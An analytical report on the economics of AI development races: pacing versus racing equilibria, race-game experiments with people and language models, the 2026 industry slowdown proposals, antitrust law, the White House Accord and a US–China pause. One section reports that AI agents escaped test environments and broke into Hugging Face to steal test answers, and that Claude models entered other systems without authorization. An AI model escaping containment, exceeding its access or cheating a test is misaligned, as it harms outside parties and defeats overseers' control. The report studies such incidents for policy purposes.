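Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. The hazard works like extra discounting, because future profits may never arrive. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is the profit growth each firm gives up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, this threshold is 0.1.

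The next table sets r at 0.3, α at 0.4 and β at 0.2. These are illustrative numbers, not estimates.

| Yearly hazard | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

In the top row, both firms prefer racing to a joint slowdown, even though the race carries a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. This means they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and have nothing to negotiate about. To slow down, they would need a reason to care about the harm to everyone else, and the model includes none.

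Once the hazard passes 0.1, both firms would be better off if both paced, but they may still race. When both slow down, each firm loses (1 − g)α, or 0.2 a year, in growth from its own slower progress and regains (1 − g)β, or 0.1, from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone loses the full 0.2. If the firms are level, slowing down alone also brings no safety, because the rival still pushes the frontier past the threshold. A firm that expects its rival to race will therefore race too. This is a trust dilemma, in which each firm gets 4 instead of the 5 it would get if both paced, because neither expects the other to pace.

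A leading firm has more control because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. Against a rival that never slows down, this is worth the lost growth only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.2 here. Above that value, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader at the threshold would do better by slowing down.

Firms that pace need a response to cheating, and the obvious one is to start racing. In the middle region this threat is believable because mutual racing is an equilibrium, as in Myerson's example of a prisoner's dilemma followed by a trust dilemma. But the threat can't make pacing work when the hazard is below 0.1, because the firms then prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing.

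Firms may also start to slow down too late. If capabilities are already above the threshold, the firms have to pause until safety catches up, and they bear the hazard while they wait. With a hazard of 0.15 in the example, two firms that are level will pause only if the wait is no longer than about a year. Otherwise they keep racing, even under the pacing strategy. With a hazard of 0.30, they will wait up to about 2.3 years.

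A leader has more to lose than a firm that is level with its rival. Under the pacing strategy, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader slows down or pauses. The leader gives up its advantage for a safer future, which is worthwhile only if the rival also paces after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down and then ends up in a race gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of under 2 percent is enough to stop the leader from slowing down.

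### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. The paper models this by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time and affects profits and risk only when the firm deploys it. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the slower pace. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, it can't catch up.

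With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, pacing can last if models stay hidden for no more than about 3.1 years. At a hazard of 0.11, the limit falls to about six months, because the less firms gain from pacing, the sooner they have to be able to detect cheating. Above 0.2, pacing can last however long models stay hidden, because a firm doesn't gain by racing against a rival that keeps pacing, even if the rival never finds out. However, the paper shows that two evenly matched firms can remain stuck in a race at any hazard if neither can see what the other is building. It also leaves out dangers from models that a company uses only internally, which may matter a great deal in practice.

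As a remedy, it proposes an outside evaluator who works inside the company and reports on models before the company deploys them, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A firm might welcome such an evaluator, because its rival will slow down only if it can check that the firm is slowing down too.

But faster detection is not always better. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can stop developing but can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

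In an extension of the model, stopping at once would be best for both firms, but each suspects that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever its interests. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. Here a moderate improvement in detection can do harm. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting, so each waits for the other to stop and neither goes first. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping at once is an equilibrium again.

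These papers and Armstrong's model seem to reach different conclusions about information because developers can use it differently in each. Armstrong's teams learn about their rivals before making a single choice, so they can use what they learn only to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and respond to restraint with restraint. A one-time announcement that two companies are nearly tied could therefore make a race worse, while regular inspections of whether they are keeping to an agreed pace could ease it.

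### How people play a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play such a race online. Each participant ran a company and faced one rival. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so players could expect about nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

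Players also earned points in each round. Each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But choosing Unsafe more often raised the risk of a setback at the end, in which a winner lost everything. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. It was half that for a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time.

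This table shows a player's expected total over nine rounds if both players stick to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At 60 and 90 percent, they face a trust dilemma, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. These cases closely resemble the first two rows of the hazard table.

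The game is also unrealistic in that the loser keeps its round earnings and faces no setback, whereas a company can't escape a shared disaster by coming second. At 90 percent, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe would do best to lose on purpose by choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on, which earns 16.6 points instead of 6.8.

The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but did not find this. They had also expected people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, and found no such link.

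The rival's previous move mattered more. In a regression that controlled for who was ahead, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits a trust dilemma, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the result as cause and effect.

The experiment gives better evidence that people copy their rivals than that falling behind makes them reckless, which is the finding in the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each player's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, they chose it less often when they were behind.

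### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared 60 players per model with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

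The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and five of the models. Its first row shows roughly what theory predicts, based on the researchers' simulation of successful strategies spreading through a population. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
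| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch. It chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

Each model showed a narrower range of behavior than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Claude Opus 5 used only two, both of which began with both sides choosing Safe, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Although GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, the rival's last move was a poor predictor of what it would do next, while for people it was the best predictor.

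Instructions affected the models much more than temperament affected people. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often than under the most cautious description. That increase reflects the intentions of whoever writes the instructions more than any preference of the model's own.

The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better, but the researchers didn't give the seven the same test.

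### What these games say about real firms

Participants stood to win £2 in about 20 minutes, which put them in a very different position from an AI company's board. They could see each other's choices, progress and risk after every round, which rival companies usually can't. Participants also couldn't talk, sign a contract or ask a government for help.

Communication alone could make a difference. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four other repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In half of the matches, the models exchanged a non-binding one-sentence message before each round. On average, these messages cut the rate at which models switched actions from 64 to 19 percent and raised the share of rounds in which both cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending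 on the game. In theory, such messages should do little in a prisoner's dilemma. The models were small and behaved erratically, though, so executives may not respond in the same way.

The experiments are most useful as a check on the mathematics. In the simulated population, Unsafe play falls from 98 to 2 percent between the two higher risk levels, but among people it didn't fall at all. So a government that strengthens deterrents against recklessness just past a calculated threshold should not count on a sudden change in behavior. People's tendency to copy their rivals suggests that an early, visible act of restraint could spread, but nobody has yet tested this by having one side slow down on purpose.

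### Which policies change the equilibrium

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest between firms. What a policy can achieve depends on which of these parts it affects.

Faster safety research has the broadest effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.04 instead of 0.1, and always racing stops being an equilibrium at 0.08 instead of 0.2. Firms facing a hazard of 0.05 could then pace, and at 0.15 a leader would slow down even if it expected its rival to race. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as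 capabilities. The model also takes g as given, but somebody has to pay for the research, and each firm would rather its rival or the government did.

Liability makes firms count harm they would otherwise ignore. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions that pacing is easier to sustain if firms bear some of society's losses, but doesn't work out how large a penalty would be needed. In the example with a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.7 and pacing is worth 5. If each firm also had to pay five years' profits after a disaster, the value of racing would fall to 5, and any larger penalty would make pacing the better choice for both. But a disaster that ends a firm's profits may leave it unable to pay, so the threat of a penalty is believable only if the firm has to buy insurance or put up the money in advance.

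Transparency has a narrower effect. It removes the reward for racing in secret, which protects a slowdown that both firms already want, but it doesn't change the value of pacing or racing together. If the hazard is too low for the firms to want a slowdown, they will race even with inspections. If they are stuck in a race that both would like to leave, inspections let each check on the other, but the firms still have to start slowing down at about the same time. A public agreement or a government request could give them a date. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said that they supported slowing down together, which suggests that they at least see themselves in a trust dilemma.

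In this model a slowdown strengthens the firm that is behind, because it can catch up while the leader waits. The leader gives up its advantage and gains only if the hazard is high enough and its rival then keeps pace. The public, which has no move in the model, would be safer but would wait longer for the benefits of better AI, which are not counted. New firms can't enter, so the model can't be used to judge whether a slowdown would mainly protect the companies already at the front, as some critics say. The model's cutoffs follow from its assumptions, but nobody has measured the hazard or the values of α and β for a real company. The case that transparency, liability and safety research would help is therefore fairly good as theory, but there is only weak evidence that any of them would be enough.

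## The AI companies' 2026 request to slow down together

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down without permission, but American AI companies may need it, because an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly could break antitrust law. In 2026 several of them asked the US government to help them slow down together. By the end of September they had signed an agreement with the White House that covered safety controls and audits but didn't limit how fast they could develop AI.

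### The incidents and the first offers

That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the companies' test environments. In the most serious case, two OpenAI models found an unknown security flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did it to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident.

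The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, but it suggested racing was more dangerous than the companies had assumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard can make both firms want to leave a race they would otherwise prefer. OpenAI could take some steps alone, and it shut down the unreleased model involved. It had also pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Several outside experts thought one might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm it. Such a pledge is weak when the company that made it also decides whether it applies.

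On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but they did not offer to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. Most of them could not have offered a slowdown anyway, because they had no authority to commit their employers to one.

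The government needed a deal less than the companies did, because it could already hold back one company's model without anyone's agreement. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But the companies had few published rules to follow. On September 9, policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework under which officials review new models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy also weakens the government's threat, because a company has less reason to change its behavior if it cannot tell what would keep its model on sale.

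Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more specific offer. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
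2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did. Evaluators do not slow a company down, but they let rivals check whether it has slowed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a slowdown may not last without such checks. The slowdown itself was conditional. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic had said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is a sensible strategy in a trust dilemma, and Anthropic gives up nothing by it as long as the others keep racing.

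Amodei compared the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank. The weakness is real, because an evaluator such as METR cannot fine Anthropic, and Anthropic can end its access. But ending access would damage the reputation for safety that helps the company recruit staff, so the promise has some value. The evaluators had started work by November.

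### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Amodei also wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. On September 14 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for a waiver or a new law, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

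The administration did not grant a waiver. Trump doubted that there was a problem to solve, and on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic argue that the executives' statements amount to an illegal agreement, "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They allege that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*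 (2026).

The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. If a court found that a slowdown had cost each subscriber $2 a month, a company with ten million subscribers would owe $720 million for a single year.

The suit relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they automatically condemn some, including agreements to limit output, which a joint pause could resemble. Even a court that weighed the benefits might refuse to count safety among them. When an engineers' association banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that such bidding would endanger the public.

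A company that decides by itself to slow down runs little antitrust risk. A joint slowdown needs commitments, inspections and penalties to last, but these would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Even talking about a joint slowdown creates antitrust risk. Players in a trust dilemma have to let each other know that they are ready to cooperate. Amodei and Altman did this in their statements, which the plaintiffs present as an offer and an acceptance.

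The risk of a lawsuit can be enough to keep a race going. In the earlier example with a yearly hazard of 0.15, pacing was worth five years' profit to each firm and racing was worth four. Each firm would give up a slowdown it wanted if it expected the slowdown to cost it more than one year's profit in damages and legal fees.

### What an exemption would allow

Antitrust law deliberately keeps sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. It punishes agreements that would let them earn more, because competition gives customers better or cheaper products. Helping the sellers cooperate would make sense if they were the only people affected.

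An exemption for AI safety makes sense if racing endangers people more than it benefits customers. But the companies may want to slow down together whether or not this is true, so their request is poor evidence of danger.

With an exemption, the companies could sign a contract that limited their speed, inspect each other's training and penalize anyone who broke the limit. They could also use these powers to avoid the cost of competing by delaying a safe product, or to agree on standards that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. The effect would depend on what the exemption covered. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would cover only the sharing of information about threats. That might help companies warn each other about an escaped agent, but it would not let them agree on a speed limit.

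Many antitrust experts think no exemption is needed. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, most of the experts who responded opposed one. The most common view was that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, though government guidance would help. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and ask for an opinion before going ahead. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the companies' request "a ruse".

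The case against an exemption is convincing for shared test methods and incident reports. Felstead thinks that separate contracts with the same auditor would also be easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies. But the case is weaker for a joint speed limit, because one company's restraint would depend on another's. Customers and state attorneys general could also still sue, even if a federal agency gave a favorable opinion.

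Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. Unlike a waiver, a law would also bind companies that do not want to slow down.

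### Whom the White House Accord binds

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Under the Accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the monitoring works. They should report to an independent board committee, which should make sure problems are fixed.

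The companies offered these controls and promised to meet regularly to work out common standards. The government offered them neither a waiver nor a law, but it did not impose new duties on them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the Accord leaves room for "laws or regulations" later. This was not a very believable threat, because Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) also reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

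Without the Accord, each company could still have adopted the same controls or stopped work on its own. Shortly before the signing, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped again. A company may stop briefly to repair its own systems even if it would not slow down for long while its rivals raced.

The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published those in the table's first two columns (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The last column describes what an outsider could check if the company published nothing further.

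| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Very little |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Very little, unless the auditor confirms it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the plan exists and what it covers |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little |
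| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Very little, and the company only has to aim for it |

The auditors have no deadline. They report to the board committee, and none of the published commitments requires the company to show their reports to the government, its rivals or the public. This is a problem for a joint slowdown, because a company's board may learn whether its own controls work while a rival deciding whether to slow down may learn nothing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's weakness a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because the auditors work for the companies they assess.

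The Accord also sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty. A company that ignored it might lose public trust, or the goodwill of an administration that has already held back models. Losing that goodwill could worry a company a good deal. But officials can punish one breach and overlook another, so no company can count on fear of punishment to restrain the others.

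The Accord may still be useful as a focal point. Six competitors now have the same list of controls and dates, which could make it easier for them to start a slowdown together later. If they allowed their auditors to share findings, they would also have part of the inspection system that a slowdown needs.

### State laws and federal subpoenas

Other laws could make some of these voluntary promises enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company does not follow its own framework. A company that wrote its Accord commitments into that framework would have a legal reason to keep them.

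This is still a modest commitment. The company can change the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for OpenAI, which was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, according to Basu. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and larger fines for repeat violations.

State laws also affect what the companies would accept from the federal government. Suppose a federal law that replaced the state rules would be worth 100 to a company and the government together. Without it, the company would get 60 and the government 10. If they have equal bargaining weights, they split the remaining 30 equally, so the company gets 75 and the government 25. If state rules reduced the company's 60 to 40, the company would get 65 and the government 35. State rules burden the company for as long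 as there is no federal law, so they directly affect this division.

The administration has been working against this advantage. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Each law the task force defeats leaves the companies better off without a federal deal, which reduces what the federal government could ask of them in return for a single national rule.

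The Accord has no penalties, but a company that falsely told customers it had hired an outside auditor could still be in legal trouble, because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

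An investigation is expensive, but it changes the bargaining over a slowdown only if a deal would end the investigation or reduce its cost. A new safety law would not automatically do either. Officials could use the investigation as a bargaining tool by offering to drop it in return for concessions, but there is no public evidence that they have. The investigation may also make companies more cautious about recording or disclosing incidents, although rivals need that information to judge the danger. A company that wanted the FTC's opinion on a joint slowdown would also have to explain its plans to the agency already investigating it.

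### Would a slowdown protect the companies in front?

Critics suspected from the start that the leading companies wanted to protect their position. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat", keeping competitors out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

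Amodei replies that Anthropic supported regulation long before it was ahead, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also argues that developers would use the time gained to research how to control the models. But he wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his critics fear.

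In Fudenberg and Koh's model a slowdown helps the firm that is behind, but a slowdown can also protect the leader, as the critics say, if it limits how fast every company advances. Suppose one company has a capability of 10 and another has 8. If a speed limit allows each to advance by 1 a year, they will be at 13 and 11 after three years, and the leader will have kept its whole lead. If a ceiling instead starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year, only the leader has to slow down, and a rival that advances by 2 a year will catch up after two years, when both are at 12. Either rule could keep out new companies if they couldn't afford the required audits and evaluators.

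Amodei had proposed limiting the rate of progress. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a ceiling on capability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If Anthropic was still ahead, each company had proposed the kind of rule that suited it better. This does not prove that either acted from self-interest, and nobody outside the companies can be sure whose unreleased models are the strongest.

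OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of predicting text. If he is right, a ceiling based on perplexity would favor whichever company was best at improving its models without improving their perplexity scores.

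Publishing the figures was a small step that OpenAI could match, like the alternating payments in Schelling's example of the two charity donors. But neither company has committed to stopping at a particular score. Without a waiver or a law, a firm agreement to stop could give the Buist plaintiffs better evidence.

The administration had gained the most by early December. It had public promises from six companies, had given up almost nothing in return and could still hold back individual models. The companies had avoided new federal duties, but those that wanted a joint slowdown had no legal protection and were defending a lawsuit over it. That lawsuit gives subscribers some power to block a slowdown. People who fear an AI disaster have no comparable power, though some have joined Team Human, a campaign for an international slowdown agreement (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The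 evidence for what each side offered is strong because most of the offers were public, but the evidence about motives and private talks is much weaker. No court has decided whether a joint slowdown for safety would be illegal.

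## The United States and China: mutual pause or threatened sabotage

No court can punish the United States or China for making or breaking an agreement, as courts can with American companies. The last step in Amodei's plan, an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, would therefore hold only while each government gained more by keeping it than by breaking it. That depends on what a state could gain by racing toward superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) while its rival held back.

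### What it is worth to race alone

Suppose that each state can pause or race. Each cell shows a state's own payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, because each state does best by matching the other. If the rival is equally likely to pause or race, both choices are worth 2, so a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause. Much of the debate about a pause depends on the value of racing alone. If it were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

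In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the number is low, using the assumptions of people who want to race. These people expect superintelligence to give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. A rival that believes this too has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. It would hold off only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how advanced the project was, or still expected to win. But a rival that doesn't understand the stakes isn't racing, so there is no need to beat it. Hiding a project that needs enormous data centers would be very hard. And a rival that still expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader little time for safety work.

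A state that avoided war would still have to control a system that could defeat its own armed forces. If it managed that, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over the country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather nobody built superintelligence. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone nothing. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. (Their printed table fits this description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's.)

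Another of their examples shows how fear can also favor a race. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold off only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 percent.

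Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint while the rival races 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a rival might steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers before the leader could dominate anyone. A pause is still unstable because racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so any suspicion that the rival will race is a reason to race too.

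They also argue that a state's choice affects its rival's. If the rival is 60 percent likely to pause when the state pauses, but only 20 percent likely to when the state races, then with the revised numbers pausing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.4. The argument holds only if the rival can see the choice in time to respond.

It also matters whether the race has started. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, found that China was not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. It also didn't find the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has been less reassuring. President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's public behavior doesn't rule out a secret project, but the finding makes it harder to argue that the United States has to race because China already is.

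### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a pause would serve a state's own interest. In its model, a state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if it loses to a rival that takes everything. A catastrophe subtracts the same amount from both states' payoffs, and that amount can be greater than 1. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses creates no such risk but moves more slowly. In the paper's first scenario, racing against an equally capable rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

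The table applies the paper's formulas to that case.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | -0.31 | -0.18 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | -0.53 | -1.04 | -1.08 | Pausing is always better |

If a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, a state prefers to pause if its rival does. Above about 8.9 times, it would pause even if its rival raced, because joining the race would add more danger than it was worth. Between those values, its choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. At 4 times, for example, it should pause if it thinks that chance is at least 31 percent.

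These cutoffs fall if winning matters less. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of a win, the cutoffs would be about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if the outcome is less predictable, because cutting safety then gives less of an advantage. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the chance of winning when racing alone to 68 percent, and the cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A clear leader is easier to restrain than its rival. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both made the same choice, it would pause whatever the laggard did once the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 1.4. But the laggard could raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader paused, and it would do so unless the harm exceeded about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

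In the model, one state eventually wins safely even when both pause, so the results describe a slow, careful contest better than a permanent ban. The results also depend on governments considering extinction much worse than defeat. If a government considers the two equally bad, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example, catastrophe adds no loss beyond defeat in this model, and both states race.

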